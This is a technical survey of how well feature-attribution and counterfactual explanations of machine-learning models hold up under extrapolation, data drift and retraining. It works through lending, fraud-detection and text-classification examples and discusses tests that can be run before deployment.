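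Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that such Shapley values are unreliable. The values explain poorly why the model predicted 6 for that entry. But the model does return −1,000 for some combinations of tax and other features, and a developer who expects unusual houses would want to know that. Running the model on specific unusual combinations would show this more clearly than a Shapley value, which averages those outputs with many others.

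### Local surrogates

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple surrogate model around it. LIME first splits the input into recognisable parts, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then makes many copies with random parts removed, which for an image means turning patches grey, and runs the model on each copy. Copies closer to the original receive more weight, according to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Finally, LIME fits a linear model with a limited number of terms to the weighted outputs and uses its coefficients as the explanation.

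Local methods such as LIME seem to suffer from extrapolation, although Hooker and Mentch write that they do not. LIME deliberately samples copies both near the original and far from it, and relies on weights to discount the distant ones. Even a nearby copy can be unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with patches greyed out. And if two features almost determine each other, a small change in one is enough to move the input outside the support of the data.

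Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the model on the altered copies. This can expose a bad fit, for example where the model is strongly curved near the input. But a good score only shows that the two agree on the altered copies, and the model may behave differently on inputs that actually occur.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend independent filling on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the corresponding things in the world. To find out what one input does, an analyst should set it by hand and leave the others at their usual distribution. Conditional filling changes the other inputs along with it, which mixes their effects with its own. The original proposal for SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, defined them by conditional filling and used independent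 filling as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right definition, and that efforts to improve it make the explanations worse.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, Aas, Jullum and Løland instead argued for conditional filling in risk management, because independent filling evaluates the model at points that never occur in the data and can give highly correlated features implausibly large values.

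Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice of filling method depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health-survey data on 25,535 people. Conditional filling gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model, because it correlates with features the model used. This is a mistake if the goal is to describe what the model computes, but it can help someone check whether a model relies on stand-ins for a feature that its developers deliberately excluded, such as race.

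Their two main experiments gave opposite results. In the first, a model predicted loan defaults, and simulated applicants changed their features to the average one at a time, starting with the feature with the largest Shapley value. Following the ranking from independent filling lowered their predicted risk much faster. This was almost inevitable, because for a linear model, the independent Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the score changes when the feature moves to the average.

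The other experiment used a model only as a tool for learning about biology. Chen and colleagues took gene activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because these values also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had not used.

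When conditions change, conditional filling builds the old correlations between features into the explanation, even though those correlations may have changed too. It also needs past cases to condition on. A typical US training sample had none with unemployment as high as in April 2020, so any conditional value at that level would have to come from a second model that is also extrapolating. Independent filling can still describe the original model's output there, but it doesn't show whether that output is sensible.

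### What the remedies assume and cost

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) presents accumulated local effects as a replacement for the partial dependence plot. The method divides a feature's range into narrow intervals. For each training case in an interval, it runs the model twice, once with the feature at the interval's upper edge and once at its lower edge, and leaves the other features unchanged. It averages the differences between the two predictions within each interval, then adds up the averages from left to right to make a curve. No case moves further than the width of its interval, so the model's inputs stay close to real data.

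Taking differences also removes the influence of correlated features. If the model is x₁ + x₂², the x₂² term is the same in both runs and cancels. Apley tested this case with 200 points along a diagonal and a decision tree. The partial dependence plot for x₁ was much too high at the low end because it used the tree's predictions in a corner with no data. The accumulated curve was close to the true line. In 50 repetitions with noisy data and neural networks, the accumulated curve was accurate every time, while many of the partial dependence plots were useless.

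The method also needs only two runs of the model per training case, however many intervals there are, whereas a partial dependence plot with 50 points needs 50. But it assumes that the intervals are narrow enough to stay near the data and still contain enough cases to average. It is also harder to read when features interact. For the model x₁x₂, with standard normal features and a correlation of ρ, the accumulated effect of x₁ is ρ(x₁² − 1), while its partial dependence is zero everywhere. Apley does not consider either clearly right and advises looking at the two features together. The accumulated effects curve stops at the feature's largest value in the training data.

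For importance scores, Hooker and Mentch recommend either drawing new values of a feature from its distribution given the other features, or removing or shuffling the feature and retraining the model. Drawing from this conditional distribution requires a model of how the features depend on one another. Retraining avoids this but takes at least one extra model per feature, and it shows how well the training procedure can do without the feature rather than how the deployed model uses it.

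The choice can change which features look important. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant when they retrained the model after shuffling, probably because other features carried much of the same information. In the lender's data, each feature determines the other, so conditional shuffling changes nothing and gives both an importance of zero, even for the model that uses only unemployment.

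In 2026, Borgonovo and colleagues proposed methods that restrict the shuffling more carefully. The main one converts each feature's values to ranks and then to the matching points on a normal curve. It predicts each converted feature from the others, shuffles the prediction errors between cases, adds them back to the predictions and reverses the conversion. Skipping the conversion can push points outside the data. With the conversion, the new points follow the original distribution exactly if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that the converted features follow a multivariate normal distribution. A variant generates artificial copies of the features, called knockoffs, under the same assumption.

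In the ten-feature simulation, which satisfies this assumption, both methods came close to the correct restricted importance for linear models and neural networks, but their results for forests varied more. In the Boston regression, which uses real data, the importance of the share of land zoned for large lots was about 220 with ordinary shuffling, 54 with knockoffs and 0.72 with the main method. Both restricted methods indicate that 220 is too high, but their values differ by a factor of 75, and we can't tell which is more accurate because the correct value is unknown. Borgonovo and colleagues also tried two scores based on accumulated local effects, one of which was still affected by extrapolation.

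Conditional Shapley values take a lot of computation to estimate. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, estimate that sampling takes 10 to 100 model runs for each v(S), compared with one for most alternatives. Frye and colleagues offer two ways to learn the conditional version. One trains a generative model to fill in absent features, and the other trains a surrogate to predict the original model's output from incomplete inputs.

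Yeh and colleagues object that the generative model can change features it should leave alone. They also prove that the surrogate's best fit to a finite data set is the average output over training cases with exactly the same values. With continuous features, usually only the case itself matches. The first feature added then receives all the credit, so averaging over the orders in which features are added gives every feature an equal share. Making the surrogate less flexible can avoid this, but they doubt that the result is then the true conditional value.

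A third approach keeps independent filling but limits it to realistic inputs. Yeh and colleagues multiply the model's output by the probability density of each input, so that rare combinations have little weight. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, show that the resulting explanation can reflect the density rather than the model. For example, if the model is exp(x₁²/2) and the two features are independent standard normals, multiplying by their density cancels x₁ and leaves a function of x₂ alone. The explanation then gives x₁ no credit, although it is the only feature the model uses.

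Taufiq and colleagues instead discard filled-in inputs that fall outside a chosen region and average over the rest. This requires a classifier for the region, which developers usually have to train on past data. It also assumes that they can work out, from the data they have, the effect of setting a feature by hand. Discarding inputs reintroduces some dependence on correlation. If the region contains only the two kinds of quarter that occurred, the unemployment-only model's contributions become 1 and 1, the same as with conditional filling. The method is defined only for inputs inside the region, so an input outside the support has no restricted value unless the analyst widens the region and accepts extrapolation again.

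These remedies keep the model's behaviour where data are missing from affecting explanations of past cases. Yeh and colleagues note that someone can also build a model to behave differently where data are missing, and so mislead explanation methods that run the model there.

### Does one explanation constrain the model elsewhere?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a user can deduce about a model from its explanation at a single input. The user starts with a set of possible models, such as all decision trees. The prediction rules out every model that gives a different answer at that input, and the explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if, on a random sample of inputs, there is a positive probability that the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of labels than before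 the explanation. Otherwise, the explanation has ruled out no predictions on other inputs.

They prove that common methods fail this test when the models can be arbitrarily complex. If the true model could be any differentiable function, neither its slope at an input nor the nearest input with a different label is informative. If it could be any decision tree, Shapley values with independent filling are not informative, even when computed exactly. Neither are anchors, which are rules that describe a box around the input and give the share of cases in the box that receive the same label. A share of 95 per cent, for example, does not show which cases make up the other 5 per cent. No finite number of explanations removes the problem.

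The explanations become informative if the user knows that the model is simple enough. Suppose a model predicts a default rate of 5 per cent when unemployment is 10 per cent, and its slope there is 0.4. Those two numbers alone don't determine the prediction at 15 per cent unemployment. But if the slope never changes by more than 0.02 for each point of unemployment, the prediction must be between 6.75 and 7.25 per cent at 15 per cent unemployment, and between 8 and 10 per cent at 20. These ranges depend mostly on the limit on how fast the slope changes, which the explanation cannot supply. A developer has to build that limit into the model or prove it separately, for the whole range in question.

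Günther and colleagues find similar thresholds for the other methods. Shapley values and anchors are informative for shallow trees, and the nearest input with a different label is informative if the model's output can change only at a limited rate. Even an informative explanation may not answer the important question. In the lender's example, contributions of 1 and 1 from independent filling rule out the unemployment-only model, but they don't distinguish a default rate of 1 per cent from one of 5 per cent.

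The theorems concern what a user can deduce with certainty, so they do not show that explanations are useless in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right on 94 per cent of held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, 99 per cent of them about atheism. A reader can reasonably expect such a classifier to do badly on text from other sources.

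That expectation assumes that the classifier treats the word in much the same way in other messages, which is easy to check by adding or deleting the word. A single explanation that reveals a dependence on message headers is a good reason to distrust the classifier on new text, but a sensible-looking explanation does not rule out another dependence that appears only on inputs nobody has tried. Hooker and Mentch describe a model whose output jumps when a feature crosses a threshold far from any observed case. Local explanations at every point in the data would show almost no effect of that feature.

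## Do explanations stay faithful as the data drift?

Checks of faithfulness need no labels, so developers can repeat them as new data arrive. Researchers who have done this found that measured faithfulness sometimes fell and sometimes rose as the data drifted. Their method of measurement probably caused some of these changes.

### Scoring an explanation by intervention

The usual check alters the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the model's output moves. For text, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, use two scores of this kind. Here p is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction, and a negative difference counts as zero:

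- Comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top words)
- Sufficiency = 1 − [p(full text) − p(top words only)]

Suppose a classifier gives a restaurant review a 90 per cent probability of being positive, and the explanation ranks "delicious" and "friendly" highest. Without those two words the probability falls to 55 per cent, so comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.35. With only those two words it falls to 80 per cent, so sufficiency is one minus the drop of 0.1, or 0.9. Chrysostomou and Aletras also rescale both scores using the model's output for an empty input, and average them over explanations that keep the top 2, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

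A comprehensiveness of 0.35 is hard to interpret on its own, because removing any two words might lower the probability. A random control measures how much removing two randomly chosen words lowers it. If that drop is 5 points, removing the words in the explanation has seven times the effect.

A weaker check is only whether the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods designed to make the contributions add up pass trivially. They would still pass if someone swapped the contributions between features.

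### A fraud detector in four later periods

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi tracked intervention scores over time in a public dataset of payment transactions. The earliest 60 per cent (354,324 transactions) formed the training period, and the rest formed four consecutive windows of 59,054 transactions each.

The model was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random until each transaction is separated from the rest. Unusual transactions need fewer splits and so get higher anomaly scores. The explanation method, ExIFFI, follows a transaction through the splits and credits the feature used at each split. A split that leaves the transaction with 5 of 100 training cases gives its feature a credit of 20, while one that leaves it with 50 gives a credit of 2.

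To score an explanation, Ozechi replaced its top five features with their medians from the training period and measured the relative change in the anomaly score:

fidelity = |new score − old score| / old score

The explanations passed the basic test. Replacing the top feature changed the score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random feature, and replacing the top 20 changed it 12.2 times as much as replacing 20 random ones.

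Ozechi kept one detector fixed and trained four others, each on a single later window. The table shows the average fidelity of the fixed detector and of the one trained on the last window.

| Detector trained on | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training period | 0.0349 | 0.0337 | 0.0327 | 0.0317 |
| Window 4 only | 0.0306 | 0.0290 | 0.0290 | 0.0289 |

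Between the first window and the last, fidelity fell by 9.1 per cent for the fixed detector and by 3.5 to 10.7 per cent for the other four. Ozechi concludes that explanations lose faithfulness under drift and need to be monitored separately.

The second row of the table does not fit this reading. If fidelity falls because inputs move away from the training data, the detector trained on window 4 should score best on window 4, but it scored best on window 1. Something about the later transactions probably lowered the score for every detector, whatever its training data.

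One possible cause of a fall in fidelity is a change in the scale of the output. Suppose that replacing the top features lowers a typical anomaly score from 0.50 to 0.48, a relative change of 4 per cent. If typical scores later rise to 0.55 and the replacement still lowers them by 0.02, the relative change is 3.64 per cent. Fidelity has then fallen by 9.1 per cent, although replacing the features lowers the anomaly score by the same amount. The distance between current values and the old medians can also change, making each replacement a larger or smaller change to the input. Dividing each window's fidelity score by that window's random control would remove some of these effects, but the 9.1 per cent fall is in the raw fidelity score.

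Detection worsened along with fidelity. The fixed detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of fraud caught, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. A related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, fell by 46 per cent. These drops would have been a much clearer warning than the change in the fidelity score. Ozechi concludes that detection metrics do not detect a loss of fidelity, but acknowledges in the discussion section that the two declined together.

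Ozechi describes the drift as covariate shift without concept shift, meaning that the distribution of the features changed but their relation to fraud did not. Between 54 and 70 per cent of the 376 features had a significantly different distribution in each later window. A separate fraud classifier showed no significant loss of performance, and adding the fraud labels did not help another classifier tell the later periods from the training period. The second test may be weak, because only 3 to 4 per cent of transactions were fraudulent and a change in the relation between features and fraud might have affected few of them.

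Ozechi also tested old explanations on updated detectors. Ozechi describes these detectors as retrained on all data up to each window, but the methods section mentions only detectors trained on one window. Replacing the features that the old explanation ranked highest had 72 to 77 per cent of the effect of replacing those that a new explanation ranked highest, and about 14 to 16 times the effect of replacing random features. The old explanation was therefore still informative about the updated detector, but less accurate than a new one.

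The shortfall was already 25 per cent in the first window and did not grow steadily afterwards, so age is unlikely to have caused most of it. Two forests trained on the same data with different random splits might disagree nearly as much, and comparing them would show how much of the shortfall is due to drift. Ozechi's advice to regenerate explanations after every update is sensible either way. The size of these effects may differ elsewhere, since Ozechi used one data set, one type of detector and one explanation method.

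### Scores that rise on unfamiliar text

Chrysostomou and Aletras found that faithfulness scores rose in many cases when they tested a classifier on text from a new source, although they had expected the scores to fall. They trained BERT, an older language model, to classify the sentiment of reviews, and tested five attribution methods on reviews from the training source and from two others.

The table shows comprehensiveness for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, which cover restaurants and other businesses. DeepLift is an attribution method that compares each network unit's activity with its activity on an empty input.

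| Test data | Random words | DeepLift | DeepLift ÷ random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| Sentences about films (SST) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 1.2 |

DeepLift's score was higher on both kinds of film text, but the damage from removing random words had increased by the same amount. Perhaps deleting almost any word affected the classifier's predictions more when the text was unfamiliar. Chrysostomou and Aletras call the higher scores misleading and recommend trusting an attribution method on new sources only if it scores better than removing random words.

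DeepLift's lead over random words stayed at 0.04 in all three rows, but the ratio of their scores fell from 1.3 to 1.2, so whether its faithfulness was unchanged or slightly worse depends on which measure one uses. In some cases the ranking did no better than random words. For a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on grocery reviews, random words scored 0.27 and DeepLift 0.25. Only scaled attention beat random words every time. It multiplies the weight that the network places on each word by the output's sensitivity to that weight.

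Two of the same researchers helped extend this work to drift over time. *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2022) tested eight explanation methods on six news, fact-checking and review datasets. It evaluated each classifier on one test set from the same years as its training data and two from later periods, and divided every faithfulness score by the score of the random control.

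Even with the control built in, faithfulness still rose for some methods and fell for others, and it usually did not follow the classifier's accuracy. On Yelp, scaled attention scored more than twice as high as random words in every period. LIME did not beat random words overall. A method's good record on old data was therefore some guide to how it would do on later data, but a drop in accuracy did not reliably show whether explanations had become worse.

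Zhao and colleagues also found that the sufficiency score conflicts with another test. They trained a second classifier on only the words that each method selected, and checked how often it matched the original classifier's predictions. On later Yelp reviews, the classifier trained on DeepLift's words matched about 80 per cent of predictions, compared with 55 per cent for words from a method with higher expected sufficiency, although DeepLift's low sufficiency implied that its words would do worst. Zhao and colleagues conclude that sufficiency is untrustworthy, even without drift.

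The two tests may disagree simply because the sufficiency test takes the original classifier outside its training data. That classifier was trained on full reviews, but the test gave it a handful of disconnected words. The second classifier was trained on fragments of text, so it did not have this problem.

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, tried to improve the scores by training the classifier to resist small changes in its input and to keep its attention on words with high attributions. For a classifier trained on SST and tested on IMDB, the comprehensiveness of scaled attention rose from 0.54 to 0.75, while the random control fell from 0.23 to 0.19. This is a large gain on unfamiliar text, but the training partly optimises for what the test measures, because it includes texts with low-ranked words masked and directly pushes attention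 towards attributions. The figures for the ordinary classifier match those of Chrysostomou and Aletras exactly, so the paper does not independently replicate the original finding.

### When the replacement is itself unfamiliar

Every intervention score must replace the features it removes with something else, such as a blank, a grey patch or a median. The replacement can create an input outside the support of the training data, for the same reason that shuffling a column can. The output may then change because information was removed or because the input is unlike the training data.

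In the lender's example, the both-needed and either-enough models both predict a default rate of 5 per cent for a bad quarter. Suppose an explanation names unemployment as the top feature, and the test lowers unemployment from 10 to 4 per cent while house prices keep falling. The predicted default rate drops by 4 points, to 1 per cent, in the both-needed model but stays at 5 per cent in the either-enough model. The same explanation therefore scores well for one model and zero for the other, because the test used a combination of low unemployment and falling house prices that never occurred in the data. Each score correctly measures its model's response to that combination, but may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in realistic cases.

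Drift complicates the test when the replacement values come from the training period. If unemployment stands at 14.7 per cent and the test replaces it with an old median of about 5 per cent, the altered input may resemble the training data more than the original does. The score is then based on the difference between the model's output when it extrapolates and its output on familiar data, so it can change when the extrapolation changes, even if the explanation's ranking is equally good.

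*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared attribution-based masking with random masking on a standard set of photographs. Masking scattered pixels could degrade the model's performance both by removing information and by making the picture look unnatural. A method that picks isolated pixels can therefore gain an advantage over one that picks connected regions, even if it is no more faithful.

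As one remedy, *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) proposes blanking random pixels during training in the same way as the later test, so that the model has already seen such replacements. A drop in output is then more likely to reflect lost information. But this training produces a different model, and its scores do not apply to a model already in use.

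Another remedy keeps the model unchanged and makes the edits more natural. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a text generator to rewrite the important words instead of deleting them. The edited texts stayed in distribution even for a general-purpose language model not tuned for the task. Part of the problem remains, because the generator also learned from past text and may write an outdated version of a new kind of document.

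### A stable explanation can be wrong

A model that isn't retrained computes the same function after the data drift, so only its inputs change. Retraining changes the function, so an accurate explanation may have to change even for the same input.

Suppose the lender retrains its unemployment-only model, and the new model uses only house prices but makes the same predictions for both kinds of quarter. The table gives the Shapley values for a bad quarter, with unemployment first and house prices second.

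| How the method fills in absent features | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 |
| Conditionally on the features kept | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The independently filled explanation reverses because changing house prices now affects the prediction and changing unemployment no longer does. It is right both times about which feature the model uses. The conditionally filled explanation stays the same, and each time it gives half the credit to a feature the model doesn't use. If the lender kept the old list of 2 and 0, the explanation would also be stable, but it would be wrong about both features of the new model.

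The correct explanation can also change with the data even when the model stays fixed. For example, a tree's predictions may rise with unemployment up to 10 per cent and then level off. If an explanation still reported the slope from below 10 per cent when unemployment reached 14 per cent, it would be stable but unfaithful to the model.

In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) studied how much explanations change after retraining. They trained small neural networks on health, credit and income data, then retrained them after adding a little random noise to the data or, for the health data, adding data from later years. All the models they compared had similar accuracy and started from the same random weights.

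The strictest comparison was whether the top five features and their signs stayed the same after retraining. On the credit data with noise, they did in 1 per cent of cases when the explanation was the model's slope, 7 per cent with LIME, 9 per cent with SHAP and 90 per cent with SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over many points close to the input.

SmoothGrad's result does not show that it is the most faithful method, because averaging removes local detail that may be noise or part of what the model computes. The low scores for the other methods are also ambiguous, because the new network may really depend on different features. Intervening on each network would help distinguish these cases.

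Meyer and colleagues also derived a bound that explains why some models keep steadier explanations. In simplified form,

change in the network's weights ≤ √(L × d / γ) + C

where d is the distance between the old and new data, L is how sharply the old model's loss responds to changes in its inputs, and C is a small constant. The remaining term, γ, is the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. A smaller change in the weights then limits the change in the model's slopes. The proof assumes, among other things, that training finds a unique best solution, so it is a guide to what helps rather than a forecast.

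The experiments agreed with its direction. On the health data, the average change in slope after retraining was 0.295 without weight decay and 0.003 with strong decay. Some of that difference may arise because weight decay shrinks the slopes themselves, leaving less to change, but the lists of top features also agreed more closely. Smoother units in the network also helped. This approach makes the model itself steadier, so its explanation can be steady and still be faithful to the model.

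A newer index measures only the stability of explanations. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define reliability as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in an explanation under small disturbances such as noise, a model update or a mild shift. A method that returned the same explanation for every input and every model would get a perfect score of 1. Sengupta and colleagues state that the index should complement tests of faithfulness, not replace them.

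### Advice that expires

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "You would have received the loan if your income had been $10,000 higher." This can be exactly true of the model on the day the lender refuses the loan. But the applicant will probably read it as a prediction of what will happen after a pay rise, when the lender may be using another model.

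Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, describe the resulting failure. A person follows the advice for months and applies again, but the lender has retrained the model in the meantime and the new model still rejects the application. The explanation was faithful to the original model but no longer applies.

Advice can also stop working even if the model never changes. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least $10,000 in savings, and an applicant with $7,000 is refused and advised to add $3,000. The applicant adds that amount over a year, but rising living costs reduce their savings by $100 a month, so they end up with $8,800 and the lender refuses them again. The rule still describes the model correctly, but the assumption that $3,000 would be enough in a year's time was wrong.

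*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that, for any fixed safety margin, some trend eventually makes the advice fail. With a margin of $1,000, the applicant in the example would succeed for up to ten months and fail after twelve. The paper also proposes a method that forecasts the applicant's future circumstances and chooses advice to suit them.

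De Toni and colleagues tested it by adding simulated trends to three data sets while keeping the classifier fixed. The table shows the share of advice that still worked on the loan data. Results for earlier methods appear as a range because there were three of them, each tested with two safety margins.

| Time step | Earlier methods (%) | Method with forecasts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78–92 | 82 |
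| 60 | 39–65 | 89 |
| 100 | 7–39 | 72 |

Forecasting helped a great deal here, though the 72 per cent varied widely between runs. On an income data set, the best earlier method still worked 97 per cent of the time at step 100, so trends do not always matter. On criminal-justice data, the forecasting method fell to 78 per cent at step 100, below the best earlier method's 87, because it had underestimated the trend. The quality of its advice depends on the accuracy of its forecast. De Toni and colleagues also had no real records of people who followed advice and applied again.

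Other methods are designed to give advice that remains valid when the model changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested six of them against eight kinds of change and found that protection against one kind may not extend to another. On breast-cancer data, one method's advice remained valid 94 per cent of the time after small changes to the network's weights, but only 11 per cent of the time after retraining from a new random start. This did not violate the method's formal guarantee, which covered only small changes in the weights. Across the data sets, those small changes altered about 1 per cent of the models' predictions, while retraining from a new random start altered nearly 5 per cent.

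The most durable method, RobX, produced advice that remained valid at least 99.4 per cent of the time on every data set and for every kind of change. Its advice also required the largest changes from the people following it. To follow more durable advice, an applicant may have to save more money than the current model requires.

Updating the advice takes less computation. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, simulated models that learn continuously from drifting data. Advice left unchanged soon stopped working, including advice from RobX. When they repeatedly adjusted the advice to fit the current model, more than 99 per cent of it worked at the end of the simulation. But a person halfway through a savings plan would find that the target had changed. New advice also takes time to follow and may itself stop working, as De Toni and colleagues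 point out.

Advice on how to change a model's decision can itself cause drift that makes the advice stop working. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) considers what happens when many loan applicants follow such advice and the lender retrains its model on the resulting data. If the advice targets features that do not themselves affect repayment, such as a signal that merely accompanies good finances, those features stop distinguishing good borrowers from bad. The best new model then gives them less weight, and applicants who followed the advice may be rejected again. Advice that improves an applicant's ability to repay is safer.

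The applicant does not have to bear all of this risk. Many models fit the same data about equally well, and *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) proposes using this choice of models to share the burden of keeping advice valid. Ferrario and Loi suggest that lenders use the record of past advice when they retrain. They also discuss an earlier proposal by Wachter and colleagues that lenders honour their advice for a set period, whatever the new model's decision. This protects the applicant without any forecast, but the lender may have to lend to people whom its current model rates as too risky, and that rating may be correct if the economy has changed.

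## What can be tested before a model is deployed?

Before deployment, developers can test a model on data from a later period than the training data, on part of the input range kept out of training, or on inputs they construct. Later and withheld data come with labels, so developers can check whether the model's predictions are right. Constructed inputs have no labels, but developers can run the model on them to see what it does and whether the explanation still matches its behavior.

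### Tests on later data

An out-of-time test uses data from a later period than the data used to build the model. A lender with loans from 2000 to 2019 might train a model on loans issued up to 2015 and test it on the rest. If the lender split the loans at random instead, both sets would contain loans from the same months, and the test would show little about how the model performs when the data change over time.

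The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on what the model is for. *Beyond IID* (2026), a large comparison of models for tabular data, gives the example of two people with the same payment records. One wants to find fraud in past payments, so a random split is fair, because the payments to be checked come from the same period as the training data. The other wants to block fraud in new payments, and so has to test on payments made after those in the training data.

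A single test period may be unusually easy or hard, so rolling splits repeat the test with several cut-off dates, for example by training up to 2009 and testing on 2010–11, then training up to 2011 and testing on 2012–13. *Drift Happens* (2026) arranges the scores in a grid, with a row for each cut-off and a column for each test period. Each row shows how one model does as its training data get older. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports both the average and the worst score over the test periods, since an average can hide one very bad period. *Beyond IID* leaves out cut-offs with less than half the data before them, because a model trained on so little would be unlike the one people would use.

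The test is too easy if information from the test period leaks into training. Labels for car-loan defaults, for example, can take nine quarters to complete. A developer who uses today's records to reconstruct the model as it stood in 2015 must therefore leave out loans made in 2014, even though their labels are now available.

Models that someone else has pretrained raise a similar problem, because their training data may include the test period. *Impermanent* (Garza and Rosillo, 2026) avoids this by having models forecast future activity in 400 popular software repositories, then scoring the forecasts as new data arrive.

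A good out-of-time score is evidence that the model's predictions match real outcomes, but only under conditions like those of the test period. US unemployment stayed near or below 5 per cent from 2016 to 2019, so a loss model could have passed a test on those years without having to predict defaults in a recession.

### Withholding a whole range

In a stricter test, the developer trains the model only on months when unemployment was below 8 per cent and tests it on months when unemployment was higher. The model then has to extrapolate, but the developer can check its predictions because the labels already exist.

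For example, suppose a developer rebuilds the line, tree and curve, which had nearly the same record on past data, using only months with unemployment, u, between 4 and 8 per cent. The line is still 1 + 0.4u. The tree's last step now runs from 7 to 8, so it predicts a default rate of 4.0 per cent for any higher unemployment rate. The curve becomes the line plus 0.02(u − 4)(u − 8). The line is again the true relationship, with the same scatter around it.

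The developer can test the explanation at the same time. Suppose all three models come with the same explanation, that the predicted default rate is 2.6 per cent when unemployment is 4 per cent and rises by 0.4 points for each additional point of unemployment. The developer uses the explanation alone to predict each model's output for every withheld month before running the model. At 9 per cent unemployment, the explanation implies a default rate of 4.6 per cent, but the tree returns 4.0 per cent.

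| Model | Prediction error, u from 8 to 10 | Average gap between rule and model, u from 4 to 8 | Average gap between rule and model, u from 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Curve | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The prediction error is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and actual default rates, and all figures are in percentage points. On an ordinary test set, the tree's error was 0.51, almost the same as the line's. Holding out the top of the range for testing shows that the tree predicts poorly there, but the curve still looks nearly as good as the line.

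Comparing the rule's outputs with the model's is a much more sensitive test, because neither contains random scatter. A few runs can show that the curve departs from the rule, whereas telling the curve from the line by their prediction errors could take many years of data. The test works only if the explanation implies a definite output for a new input. A list of feature contributions for one past loan doesn't imply an output for a new loan unless someone adds a rule for extending it.

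Low prediction error in the withheld range is evidence that the relationship holds in the world there. If a rule drawn from past inputs also closely matches the model's outputs on new inputs, that is evidence that the rule still describes the model. Testing an explanation of one particular output requires a different check, which is to change the inputs of that case and see how the output changes.

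A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In 2020, the rule would have described the line perfectly, but both would have overpredicted defaults. The tree would have departed from the rule and predicted defaults more accurately, but only because its predictions levelled off while government aid happened to keep defaults low.

Developers normally retrain on all their data before deployment, so the withheld-range test was run on a different model from the one they deploy. Applying the result to the new model assumes that it behaves beyond its training limit of 10 per cent much as the tested model behaved beyond its limit of 8 per cent. D'Amour and colleagues found that a different random seed can change behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, so it makes sense to repeat the test with several seeds and then check the final model on constructed inputs.

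A large number of withheld cases can also give false confidence. In US national data for 2000 to 2019, unemployment exceeded 8 per cent only between 2009 and 2012. A lender may have a million loans from those years, but they all come from one recession with one set of government policies.

### What the benchmarks found

Yao and colleagues collected five datasets that change gradually over time and trained models on the earlier years. The table compares the scores of models with ordinary training on held-out cases from those years and on cases from later years. Scores are the percentage of correct predictions, except for deaths in hospital. The score there is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, expressed as a percentage.

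| Task | Same years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from school yearbook photographs | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Field of a research paper from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The average drop in this table is 11.5 points, or about 15 per cent of the original score, though the paper's summary gives 20 per cent. None of the 12 alternative training methods was consistently better than ordinary training. The decline was not always steady. Models trained on yearbook photographs from before 1970 did better on photographs from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s, so a model's age does not reliably predict its accuracy.

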